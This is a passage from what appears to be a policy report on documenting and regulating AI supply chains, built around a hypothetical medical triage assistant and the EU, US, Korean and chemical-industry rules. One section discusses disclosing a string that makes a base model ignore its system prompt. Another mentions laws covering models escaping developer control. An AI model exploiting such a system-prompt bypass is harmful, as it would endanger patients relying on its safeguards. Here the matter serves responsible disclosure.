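Company D has to describe it anyway, because the rules for high-risk systems apply to the whole product. Annex III lists emergency patient triage among its sensitive uses, so the assistant is very likely high-risk. It is probably also a medical device, which is a separate way to qualify as high-risk.

The two routes have different deadlines. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary, puts AI embedded in medical devices under the August 2028 date. The amended Act requires companies with a system in both categories to follow the assessment procedure for the product. But it also applies the December 2027 date to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, with no exception for those that are also medical devices, so D would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

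Under Article 11, D must draw up the technical documentation before it sells the assistant and keep it up to date. The documentation must contain the Annex IV information and give authorities enough evidence to judge whether the system complies. If the assistant is a medical device, EU medical-device law already requires technical documentation, so D could not wait until 2027 to start writing. The European Commission allows D to combine the documents for both laws into a single set.

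Annex IV covers pre-trained components, so D has to account for a model that B altered and C compressed, even though neither B nor C has to give the authorities its own record. D can negotiate for the information or run its own tests. If neither works, it can choose another model.

D could also unexpectedly take on A's duties. If A were based outside the EU and had clearly excluded the EU market in its licence, the guidelines would treat a company that built the model into a product for that market as the model's provider. D would then have to document a training run of 15 trillion tokens that it had no part in, so it should read the licence before it builds anything.

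If D has lawfully sold at least one copy of the assistant before the deadline, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new rules until it makes a significant change to that design. The amending regulation has no numerical test for "significant", so D could argue that a new system prompt or a different 4-bit file is a minor update, even if it affects which patients the assistant rates as urgent. A system intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, which may matter if the hospital is public.

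A national authority would normally supervise D. The AI Office instead supervises some systems whose maker also made the underlying model, but D built on someone else's model, and the AI Office's role excludes medical devices. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is normally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized companies, the lower figure applies. If D were one of these, with a turnover of €40 million, its maximum fine would be €1.2 million.

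The hospital does not have to write technical documentation for the assistant. As a deployer, it has other duties, such as following the instructions for use, and a public hospital may have to assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights.

### The United States

The main American laws on AI safety records are state laws that apply to a few very large developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Company A's model is below California's threshold by a factor of about 140.

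The heaviest duties apply to frontier developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must review it at least once a year. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and their reasons for the change within 30 days.

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes the release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put all this in a system card instead of a separate document.

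Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why, so readers can at least see that something is missing. In the EU, by contrast, most of the documentation goes to authorities or business customers, and the public has a right only to the training summary.

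SB 53 would be of little use to the hospital even if A's model were large enough. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An assistant that missed 60 heart attacks over a year, one patient at a time, would not meet that definition.

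The state's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks. The company denied any breach. It said the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and it did not believe this one could. Whether or not the allegation is right, the group could make it only because the law makes a developer's published promises legally binding. Such promises need precise wording, since the two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had promised.

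New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows a similar approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety protocols and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act would not apply to the triage companies either.

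The federal government uses its purchasing power instead. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on how agencies should buy large language models. Agencies have to obtain an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way for them to give feedback. The memo applies to agencies directly and to suppliers only through their contracts. If the triage hospital belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, the department would probably have to ask for these documents, and D would have to supply them to win the sale.

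But the memo's purpose is to make sure models are truthful and politically neutral. D could satisfy it with a model card that left out how often the assistant missed an urgent case, unless the hospital also asked for that.

### South Korea

South Korea has a binding documentation duty that fits the triage assistant more closely. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers "high-impact" AI, which includes uses in healthcare. Companies that offer such systems must manage their risks, arrange for human oversight and keep documents showing what they did to make the systems safe and reliable. If D sold the assistant there, it would probably need a record now, nearly two years before the EU's date for high-risk systems. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the duty may have had little effect on companies so far.

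### Which companies each law reaches

The table assumes that every company does business in the place concerned.

| Law | Company A | Company B | Company C | Company D | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes, with fewer duties if its release is fully open-source | No, 100,000 times below the threshold | Probably not | Only if A excluded the EU market | No |
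| EU rules for systemic risk | No, 14 times below the threshold | No | No | No | No |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | No | No | No | Yes, probably from December 2027 | Only as a deployer |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No, 140 times below the threshold | No | No | No | No |
| US memo M-26-04 | Only through requests from D | Only through requests from D | Only through requests from D | Yes, by contract, if a federal agency buys the assistant | Yes, if it is federal |
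| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No, unless it offers a high-impact product itself | Same as A | Same as A | Probably | Probably not, if it only uses the assistant |

### Should the law reach Company B directly?

None of these laws directly requires B to document its fine-tuning. The best reason to require it is that only B can document this work properly, because B knows what was in the 50 million tokens, which tests it ran and which it skipped. One of the Commission's reasons for regulating those who heavily modify systemic-risk models is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such modifications will change the risk. A cannot foresee what B's much smaller modification will do either.

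Lowering the threshold would be a poor solution. To cover B, the Commission would have to reduce it from a third of the original computation to 1/300,000. That would also cover many people who fine-tune models, including students and hobbyists, and it still wouldn't separate harmful modifications from harmless ones.

The Commission bases its main argument against wider regulation on ordinary product law, which treats a product as new only after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. It also wants a test that companies can apply easily, and for most developers to be able to build on existing models without heavy paperwork. These concerns are reasonable. Hugging Face hosts well over a million models, and many of the people who upload them earn nothing from them. Some are anonymous or live outside the EU, so a duty to write records would be hard to enforce. B might also stop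 publishing its model because of the duty, which would leave D with less to test.

A further objection is that D's duties may be enough. If D tests the finished assistant thoroughly, it should find dangerous behaviour whether A, B or C caused it, and the hospital has one company to hold responsible. This is partly persuasive, but thorough testing depends on knowing where to look. If B had retested its model only in English, D could easily do the same and miss a fault that appeared in Korean, unless B's record included a line saying which languages it had tested.

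Basing the duty on the model's intended use would probably be better. Anyone who offered a modified model for a purpose listed in Annex III would have to name the original model, describe the new data, and publish the results of the same safety tests before and after the change. This would apply to B, which presents its model as medical, but not to a student who fine-tuned a model to write poetry. B could try to avoid the duty by labelling the model "for research only", but D would then have to explain in its own documentation why it was using a research model in a hospital.

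Article 25 of the amended AI Act already requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its model's supplier that covers the information the provider needs. But D's supplier is C, and a contract between C and D creates no obligation for B.

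## How does safety information pass from one supplier to the next?

Company D's only supplier contract is with Company C, so if Company B tested its medical model only in English, D would normally learn that from C. But B has never heard of D, and C may have read B's model card once, when it chose the model, and kept no copy.

### Why information gets lost

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but may not be able to find out about anyone further away. D is one step from C, two from B and three from A, so A may well be beyond D's horizon. A can see even less looking toward D, and may not know about B.

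Assessing a risk requires knowing both how a model was made and where it is used, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases nobody knows enough about both. They conclude that risk management is arguably the wrong way to regulate AI supply chains. That conclusion is too strong for the triage assistant, because D can test the finished product without knowing its full history. But if D finds a fault, it may be unable to tell which company caused the fault or how to fix it.

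The horizon can hide things that are currently running. *Position is Power*, a 2025 paper on system prompts, points out that each organisation in a chain can add its own prompt but see only that one. C could place standing instructions ahead of D's, such as an instruction to keep answers short. D would then see its triage assistant ask too few questions and not know why. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes hidden overlaps between suppliers. If the medical text B bought contained some of the 400 cases that D later used as a test, D's result would look better than it should.

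*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a user may never learn about a risk. A supplier may know about it and keep quiet, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several companies' components interact, and appear only when someone uses the product. A contract can require a supplier to share what it knows, but it can't make anyone disclose a risk that nobody knows about yet.

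Outsiders can't easily fill the gaps, because few people have mapped who supplies whom. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026) describes empirical documentation of these relationships as relatively underdeveloped.

### What Article 25 requires

The AI Act relies mainly on contracts to pass safety information from one supplier to the next. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it must make a written agreement. The agreement specifies the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* shows that the July 2026 amendment added AI models to the list by name.

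For the triage assistant, D and C need such an agreement. It might require C to describe its quantisation method, share its test results, give notice before it replaces the model file and let D test the new file first. It should also cover logs, because D has to keep the logs under its control but some of the most useful ones may be on C's servers. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amendment, recommends that contracts also settle who handles incident support, audits, security and help with regulators.

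Suppliers that offer tools and components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. A therefore can't rely on it, and B probably can't either, since a medical fine-tune of a general model can usually still do many other things.

C doesn't have to answer everything D asks. In the CERRE paper on information sharing, Schnurr reads the duty as covering only information that D needs to meet a specific legal obligation. The more a component affects the product's risks, the more D could reasonably ask about it. For example, D could ask C which kinds of medical questions the compressed model handles worse than B's original, but asking for all of C's internal test data would probably go too far.

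Article 25(2) instead applies when someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one. If the hospital had bought a general office chatbot and started using it to rate patients' urgency, the hospital would become the provider of that high-risk system in place of the chatbot's maker. The maker would still have to cooperate. Since the amendment, this explicitly includes handing over sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing.

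Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft Act for making companies at the end of the chain responsible for development work they could not control, while the developer had no obligations. The duty to cooperate partly fixes this, but it does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital would then bear the whole burden.

Companies have little official help in drafting these agreements. Article 25 allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document with no official status, is for public bodies buying a finished system. A public hospital could use it with D, but it wasn't written for D's contract with C. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the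 draft guidance the Commission published in May 2026 covers only which systems count as high-risk, and that guidance on the obligations will come later.

### Direct reporting or a chain?

Schnurr compares two ways to pass on safety information. With direct reporting, every supplier gives its information to the provider of the finished system. In a chain, each supplier gives its information to the next company, which adds its own and passes everything on.

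For a single triage assistant, both arrangements need the same number of agreements. The chain saves work for D, and saves work overall once several products share suppliers. The last row assumes that 100 companies like D build high-risk products on C's service.

| | Direct reporting | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements for one assistant | 3 (A–D, B–D, C–D) | 3 (A–B, B–C, C–D) |
| Agreements that D has to negotiate | 3 | 1 |
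| Agreements between companies that already have a contract | 1 (C–D) | 1 (C–D) |
| Agreements for 100 such products | 300 | 102 |

When n suppliers form a chain that ends in k products, reporting safety information directly from every supplier to every product takes n × k agreements, while passing it along the chain takes n + k − 1.

Schnurr prefers the chain, mainly because direct reporting is often impossible. D can't sign an agreement with a company it can't identify, or with one that doesn't know its model is used in a hospital. A chain also uses each company's knowledge of its own suppliers, so it can adapt quickly when one of them changes. And companies that already do business together have a commercial reason to cooperate.

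The Act's wording only partly supports this view. Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the provider and its suppliers, and Schnurr accepts that this points towards direct reporting. Recital 88, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, points the other way because it refers to components "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". D incorporated C's service, but C chose B's model. Schnurr wrote in June 2026, before the amendment took effect. Article 25(4) now lists AI models by name, which makes it a little harder to argue that a model's developer owes the final provider nothing.

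Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. In the triage chain, only C would have the duty. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely does not cover what happens further up the chain, which depends on the suppliers' own contracts. So the law would support the link between C and D, but the links from A to B and from B to C, which carry everything A and B know, would be voluntary.

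CERRE is a think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the series support or input, though the paper presents its views as the author's own. Large technology suppliers would benefit from a narrow duty, so the argument deserves careful scrutiny.

### When one company in the chain fails

A company in the middle of the chain can lose information by summarising it. B might write that its model gave unsafe answers to 2% of risky questions in English, and that it tested no other language. If C shortens this to "B tested the model for medical safety", D will have no reason to test the model in Korean.

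Hopkins and colleagues studied a mathematical version of this problem. In their example, the maker of a hiring tool has to explain the tool's decisions but can examine only its own model, so it must combine its explanation with those from its suppliers. Each explanation is a set of slopes, which estimate how much a model's output changes when an input changes slightly. The maker multiplies the slopes to explain the whole system. If a CV-reading service adds 2 points per year of experience, and the hiring tool adds 0.5 to the final score per point, each year of experience adds 1 to the final score. If both companies overestimate their slope by 20%, the combined estimate is 44% too high. If four companies in a row each overestimated by 20%, the combined estimate would be more than double the true figure.

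Hopkins and colleagues proved that random errors can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. They also simulated chains of small neural networks and compared the combined explanations with those from someone who could examine the entire system. The two diverged more as the chain got longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. People who followed the combined explanation to get a rejection reversed would have had to change more about themselves than necessary.

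The results come from artificial networks and numerical explanations, so they don't show how much is lost when companies pass on documents. Unlike an estimate, a document can pass through any number of companies unchanged, so C should forward B's signed record whole and attach its own, even if D would prefer one short summary.

Delays also add up. If D asks C a question that only A can answer, C has to ask B, and B has to ask A. If A, B and C each take two weeks to reply, D waits six weeks.

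Any company in the chain can also withhold information, and D would not notice. Suppose each company has a 90% chance of passing on a warning. A direct message from A would reach D 90% of the time, but one relayed through B and then C would arrive only 73% of the time.

Contracts can set deadlines and require companies to forward original documents, but only if the customer has some bargaining power. Cobbe and colleagues describe AI services sold on standard terms that smaller customers cannot negotiate, and which the supplier can change or withdraw. Schnurr accepts that unequal power can stop companies from reaching good agreements, and that cooperation may break down after a serious incident, when people need it most.

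C could also refuse to take part. Schnurr would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms of service. A one-sentence exclusion would free C from having to provide documents, answer D's requests, open its model for testing, share logs or help investigate an incident. The case for allowing this is that a company selling a general service shouldn't have to meet hospital standards because of one customer, and might otherwise raise its prices or leave the market. If the exclusion is honest, D also learns before it builds anything that it needs another supplier.

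C might add the sentence and keep selling to hospitals' suppliers. Schnurr would therefore disregard the exclusion if C had a contract for the high-risk system and had known about and accepted that use, for example because it advertised its service for triage. This exception is sensible, but D might have to prove what C knew. Unlike Article 25(2), Article 25(4) contains no such opt-out, and it would be better not to add one for companies that sell to identified customers. C can ask each new customer whether its product is high-risk, and turn down those it doesn't want to support.

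On balance, the chain is better for routine documents and questions, because D can actually set it up, but it is a poor way to send urgent warnings. A should publish those where D can find them without help from B or C, as with the earlier advisory that D's software matched to its bill of materials.

### Warnings and answers

A supplier can send a warning unasked or answer a customer's question. Schnurr, following an earlier white paper, calls these "push" and "pull". C has to push the news that it is about to replace the model file, because D would not know to ask. D has to pull information that matters only to its own product, such as whether C has seen the model underrate chest pain when patients call it indigestion. Pushing is more work for the supplier, which has to keep up-to-date contact details for everyone who uses its product. An agreement between C and D should include both.

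Under Measure 1.2 of the EU Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), model providers that have signed the Code must publish contact details for companies that want to build on their models, and give these companies the parts of the model documentation meant for them. Providers must also answer requests for any other information the companies need to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to comply with the EU AI Act. They must answer within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after receiving the request except in exceptional circumstances. They may still protect trade secrets.

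This could give D a way to reach A without going through B and C, since D doesn't need a contract with A to make a request under the Code. But A would have to be a signatory, and the measure doesn't apply if A's model qualifies for the open-source exemption. A could also object that D was building on B's model rather than A's. Even if A accepted the request, the 14-day deadline applies only to answering it, not to telling D about a fault that D hasn't asked about.

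### Services that an agent chooses while it runs

All of these arrangements assume that D knows its suppliers before the assistant goes on sale. Suppose D lets the assistant act as an agent that looks up patients' medicines online. The agent might consult a national database one day and a pharmacy's website the next, because the website now ranks higher in the search results. The pharmacy would then be a supplier to a high-risk system for a few seconds, possibly without the pharmacy or D knowing.

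Cobbe and colleagues noted in 2023 that a supply chain can take a different form each time it runs, depending on the data, and that its full structure may be clear only once it has produced a result. In their example, software that detects a face in a video calls a second company's service to identify the person, and then a third to raise an alert.

The AI Act Service Desk advises that AI agents are not a separate category under the Act, so the ordinary rules for systems and models apply to them. But Article 25(4) requires a written agreement, and D can't sign one with the operator of a website its agent hasn't found yet. The open-source exemption doesn't clearly help, because a website that is free to use usually has no open-source licence. Schnurr considers it unsettled whether such services are exempt. Under Schnurr's proposal, they would have no obligations to D because they have no contract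 with it.

That seems fair to the pharmacy, but it leaves D responsible for information it has never checked. D could limit the agent to a list of approved services and make agreements with their operators. This would make the agent less flexible, which is a reasonable trade-off in a hospital. If D needs an open web search, it should at least log which site the agent used and what the site returned, and test how the assistant behaves when a site is wrong or out of date. The safety record could then list the approved services and describe the rest as unverified.

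### Open-weight models and their unknown users

Open weights cause the opposite difficulty. D can identify A and B from the lineage in the record, but neither has a customer relationship with anyone below it. B accepted A's licence when it downloaded the model, and C accepted B's. Such a licence usually permits use of the files under certain conditions, but it doesn't normally oblige the developer to answer questions.

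Article 25(4) seems to cover A, because A supplied a general-purpose model that ended up in a high-risk system. But if thousands of companies use the model, A can't negotiate with each of them, and most have never told A they use it. Under Schnurr's reading, A has no duty to D. A has separate duties as a model provider, but the open-source exemption may remove the most useful ones.

For models like these, publication has to take the place of a contract. A and B can attach their safety records to the model files, publish a contact address and offer a mailing list for warnings. C can subscribe before it starts selling access. C should tell D plainly what it couldn't find out, so that D can run any missing tests itself. If the gaps are too large, D can ask C for a different model, which may be the only way anyone in the chain can put pressure on B.

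### Reports from the hospital back to the developers

The hospital's nurses will see failures that none of the four companies saw in testing. If they tell only D, D may fix its own prompt while the same fault remains in every other product that uses the model.

The company in the middle is often best placed to spot a pattern. Suppose C's compressed model makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 10,000 cases, and each of C's 100 customers handles 2,000 cases a month. Each customer will see the mistake about once every five months and may dismiss it as a fluke. If they all report it, C will hear of about 20 a month. Schnurr therefore wants information to flow up the chain as well as down, and wants suppliers to tell their customers about serious incidents in other systems that use the same component.

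Little safety information was passing between suppliers when the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, reviewed the practice using figures from early 2025. Pratt and Tanjaya's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* found that model providers collected some information about usage, effects on society, incidents and user feedback, but generally didn't share it, even in aggregate. Anthropic's reports on how people use its models were an early exception. Providers of closed models monitored for abuse and let users send feedback, but seldom published what they learned. There was little evidence that anyone tracked how people used open models.

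Pratt and Tanjaya found that model providers may have no access to data from the products built on their models. The companies that make those products have the data, but privacy rules and worries about competitors may stop them from sharing it. There is no agreement on who should report what, so each company can say another is responsible. Reporting a failure may also bring lawsuits or bad publicity, which discourages companies from doing it. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest that the companies deploying applications may be best placed to collect usage information, with model providers combining and publishing it.

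The AI Act supplies some of the raw material. Deployers of high-risk systems have to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, and Teichmann describes logging as a two-way interface that also gives feedback to model developers. But the hospital can't send C a folder of patients' messages. A useful report could be much smaller:

> In the service version of 3 October 2026, the assistant rated chest pain as non-urgent in 4 of 1,100 cases after the patient called it indigestion. A nurse corrected all four. We can reproduce the fault with the three invented messages attached.

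C could investigate this invented report without learning who the patients were. It could then warn its other customers and send the test messages to B. How much of the underlying evidence each company should see is a separate question of confidentiality.

### What chemical suppliers have to do

The chemical industry has had compulsory rules for passing on safety information for years. The EU's chemicals law, REACH (*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2007), requires a supplier of a hazardous substance to give the customer a free safety data sheet no later than the day it first supplies the substance.

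The supplier must also update the sheet "without delay" in the cases listed in reachonline.eu's *Article 31*, including when there is new information about hazards or new information that may affect how people should control the risk, and when the substance is officially restricted. The supplier must then send the new version, marked with the revision date, to everyone it supplied in the preceding 12 months, even if they don't ask for it.

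Title IV of the regulation, *Information in the Supply Chain* (2018), requires more than the data sheet. Suppliers must pass certain information down the chain even for substances that don't need a sheet. A company must also tell its supplier if it learns of a new hazard or has reason to doubt the safety measures on the sheet it received, and distributors must pass the message up the chain. REACH therefore creates the kind of chain Schnurr recommends, except that the law applies to every link.

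AI law could copy much of this. C knows who its API customers are, so it could send them all a dated revision of its record whenever it changed the model file or learned of a new fault. D could do the same for hospitals, and the law could require each customer to report new dangers to its supplier. No company would need to identify others beyond the next link in the chain.

A 12-month limit works better for chemicals than for models. A factory uses up a drum of solvent, so the limit will cover many of the people who still have some, but a model file never runs out. If C had obtained B's model 15 months ago, it would miss the update while still using the model for thousands of patients a day.

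Chemists can often estimate the hazards of a mixture from those of its ingredients, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a fine-tuned model or a model combined with a filter. Each company that changed the model would therefore have to add its own test results before passing the record on.

Finally, REACH depends on suppliers knowing whom they supplied. A chemical company has invoices and delivery addresses, while A may have only a download count. Even if the law gave A the same duty to send out updates, A could send them only to people who had left an address when they downloaded its model.

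## Who should see which parts of the record?

Company D has to decide which parts of the record to show to whom, within limits set partly by law. If C forwarded B's whole record to D, and D sent everything on to the hospital, most of the people who received it couldn't use it. A nurse with a full waiting room won't open a 50-page test report, and a patient may not know what quantisation is. B also may not want competitors to learn where it bought its medical text.

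### What each reader has to decide

| Reader | Decision | What they need from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether the assistant may stay on the market | The full documentation, including D's reasons for accepting the risks |
| Independent auditor | Whether the evidence supports D's statements | The test cases, the assistant's answers and a working copy to test |
| Engineer at D | Whether to build on C's service, and which safeguards to add | Exact versions, test settings, and examples that reproduce each known fault |
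| Hospital's purchasing officer | Whether to buy the assistant, and on what conditions | Intended and excluded uses, results for similar patients, and who is responsible |
| Nurse | Whether to accept this rating for this patient | The few situations in which the assistant is often wrong |
| Researcher | Whether a fault affects one product or many | Results and methods in a form that allows comparison between products |
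| Patient who got bad advice | Whether to complain, and to whom | What the assistant did in their case, who checked it, and what D already knew |
| General public | Whether hospitals should use such systems, and whether anyone is supervising them | A plain summary, serious incidents, and what regulators did about them |

One document would serve these readers badly. In the specimen record, the assistant underrates chest pain when the patient calls it indigestion. To fix this fault, an engineer needs the messages that set it off, the test settings and the model version. A nurse needs one sentence on the screen when a patient mentions indigestion, and would never find that warning if D wrote only for the engineer.

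Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should start from who will read a report and what those people have to decide. They point out that some readers care about the model, some about the system and some about the company as a whole. Benchmark scores may help a researcher or a customer but mean little to an investor. Wallace works at the Partnership on AI, whose draft disclosure recommendations the article discusses, and Allison-Hope consults for the coalition. They draw on decades of work in sustainability reporting and offer no test of how people read AI records, but their main point doesn't need one, because the nurse and the engineer plainly have different jobs.

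One risk of separate versions is that D could put the bad news in the engineers' version and leave it out of the one for buyers. Allison-Hope and Wallace borrow a test from financial reporting, where information is "material" if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the main readers' decisions. By that test, D could leave the quantisation method out of the buyer's summary but would have to include the indigestion fault. Every version should also carry the same record number, so that a hospital can tell whether its summary and D's full report describe the same assistant.

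### How EU rules divide access

The Model Documentation Form marks each item as intended for downstream providers, the AI Office or national authorities. Under the Code of Practice, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider keeps the items intended for the AI Office and national authorities until the AI Office asks for them, either for its own work or on behalf of a national authority.

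Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only what is strictly necessary for the authority's task at the time. For example, a national authority checking D's assistant could ask the AI Office to obtain details of A's training. Recipients must keep the information confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act and protect it against cyberattack. The Code only encourages providers to consider publishing any of it.

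These limits make it safer for A to write candidly, and they stop an authority from collecting trade secrets it doesn't need. But they require the authority to know what to ask. Until someone notices that the assistant misses heart attacks, nobody can explain why A's training details are strictly necessary to investigate the problem.

The form also withholds some information from the people who could use it. D's engineers would be the ones testing for faults inherited from a "teacher" model, but A may mention the teacher only in an item reserved for regulators. The engineers should at least know that there was one.

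The rules differ for the Model Report on a model with systemic risk. The provider gives it to the AI Office unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions, while the public may receive a summary. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies the same confidentiality rules to what providers send the AI Office as to the form. It also encourages providers to cooperate with the companies that build on their models, including through information-sharing agreements, though these would have to protect anything sensitive.

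Giving the full report confidentially to a single regulator protects the public only if the regulator has time to study it. When the Code came out in July 2025, the chairs who led the drafting supported a call to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that nobody at the Office had the job of following frontier AI development and working out what it meant for the Office.

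### Three channels for sharing information

For high-risk systems such as the triage assistant, Schnurr sorts information from suppliers into three channels according to how sensitive it is.

The first is publication, which suits general facts such as what a component is for and how it works. It saves the supplier from answering the same question for every customer, provided the published document always states which version it describes. The second is a private exchange between two companies, perhaps under a non-disclosure agreement. Schnurr would use this for performance results, test procedures and anything specific to one customer's product.

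The third channel is for information that is too sensitive to give a customer but shows that the supplier has managed a risk. Schnurr's examples are internal procedures, data sources, and security weaknesses. The supplier would show these to a regulator, or to a trusted private third party that checks them and keeps them confidential.

The third channel leaves a legal gap because it sends the information to a regulator instead of D. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between D and its supplier so that D gets the information it needs to comply with the law. An arrangement with a private third party can fit if D eventually gets the third party's assurance. Sending the information to a regulator changes who is owed it, and Schnurr thinks official guidance would be needed on when this fulfils the supplier's duty. It could also be unfair to D, which would remain responsible for the assistant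 without knowing something about it that both its supplier and its regulator knew.

Where Schnurr places performance results is also debatable. Suppliers may regard them as commercially sensitive, but buyers need them to choose between products. If every supplier shared its results under a separate non-disclosure agreement, the hospital could not easily compare two assistants, and a researcher might not see the results for either. Safety results for a product already on sale should be public unless there is a specific reason to withhold them. The results of tests that C runs specifically for D can stay confidential between them.

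### Reasons to withhold, tested on real items

There are four good reasons to withhold part of a record. Publication could give away trade secrets, expose a security weakness, spread dangerous knowledge or reveal personal data. Each reason usually applies to only some details of an item, so it helps to consider each detail separately.

#### Where the training data came from

Suppose Company B bought 8 million of its 50 million tokens from a small medical publisher. B might want to keep the publisher's name private because a competitor who knew it could buy the same text. The text might also include notes about real patients. B might also have a less respectable reason for secrecy, such as avoiding a copyright claim.

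D needs to know which languages and specialties the text covers, how old it is, and whether any of D's 400 test cases appear in it, but not the publisher's name. B can answer most of this in a public summary. To check for overlap, B and D could each give their files to a third party, which would compare them and report only the number of matches, so neither company would see the other's text. If it found 40, D could drop those cases to get a more accurate miss rate. If all 12 of the assistant's misses were among the other 360, the rate would rise from 3% to 3.3%.

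An auditor who doubted B's summary could read samples at B's office without taking a copy. This protects the text but makes the auditor's conclusion hard for others to check. The auditor should therefore publish what the inspection covered, when it took place and which version of the model it applied to, because D would learn almost nothing from a statement like "Data sources verified".

Some people need more than a summary. A patient whose notes ended up in the text may need to know exactly where B got them, and a data protection authority would need to be able to find out.

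#### A weakness nobody has repaired

In the earlier example, Company A discovers that a string of characters makes its base model ignore the system prompt. If A publishes the string at once, anyone can type it into the triage assistant. If A keeps quiet, the hospital can't protect itself, and someone else may find the string anyway.

Software companies often handle this with staged release. Whoever finds a weakness tells the supplier first, allows a fixed time for repairs and then publishes the details. That suits a model that runs only on its developer's servers, where one repair protects every customer. But A released its model as open weights, so it doesn't know who has copies, and any warning that reached everyone who has one would in effect be public.

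A can still publish part of the information on the first day. It could name the affected versions, describe the effect and advise users not to rely on the system prompt as their only safeguard. It could give the string to companies such as C and D that identify themselves and need it to test a filter, then publish it once they have had time to act. An attacker might work out the string from the warning, but the hospital could tell its nurses that same day to take extra care. Schnurr's third channel would be a poor choice here, because a regulator can't add a filter to D's product.

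#### The results of a biological-risk test

When a developer tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, some of the prompts and answers may be dangerous in themselves. Another reason to keep the questions private is that a developer could train its next model on them, and a high score would then mean little.

A test's score is much less sensitive than its questions and answers. Nobody can make a virus just from knowing that OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on a virology test. A developer can also publish the test method and the human experts' results, while restricting the questions and answers to the AI Office and to specialist evaluators who can store them securely.

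The hardest case is a high score for a model that people can already download. A would-be attacker could use the score to choose which model to download, and the developer couldn't recall it. A short delay in publishing the score seems justified while governments and hosting sites decide what to do. Keeping the score secret permanently would be worse, since companies would go on building products on the model without knowing about the danger.

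#### Test cases from real patients

The specimen record has five randomly chosen test cases attached. If they came from real patients, removing the names might not make them anonymous, because a rare illness, an age and a date could still identify someone. D could show the originals to an authorised auditor and publish reworded versions. It should say that it reworded them, since small changes in wording can change the assistant's rating.

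Whenever D withholds something, it should state in its place what kind of information it removed, why, and who has seen the full version. Readers can then tell a withheld result from a test that D never ran. California's law on frontier models already requires something similar.

### US health software: a record written for clinicians

The United States has tried giving professional users a detailed record. Since January 2025, certified health-record software that supplies a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on health AI, these include who developed and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data and how well it works. The California Attorney General compared them to a nutrition label in a 2026 letter, but they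 were never meant for everyone. Healthcare Dive reported when the rule was new that developers had to give access to "a limited set of identified users".

The responsible agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), told clinicians in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) that the information could help them comply with a federal rule against discrimination in decision-support tools. ONC also predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis detection alone.

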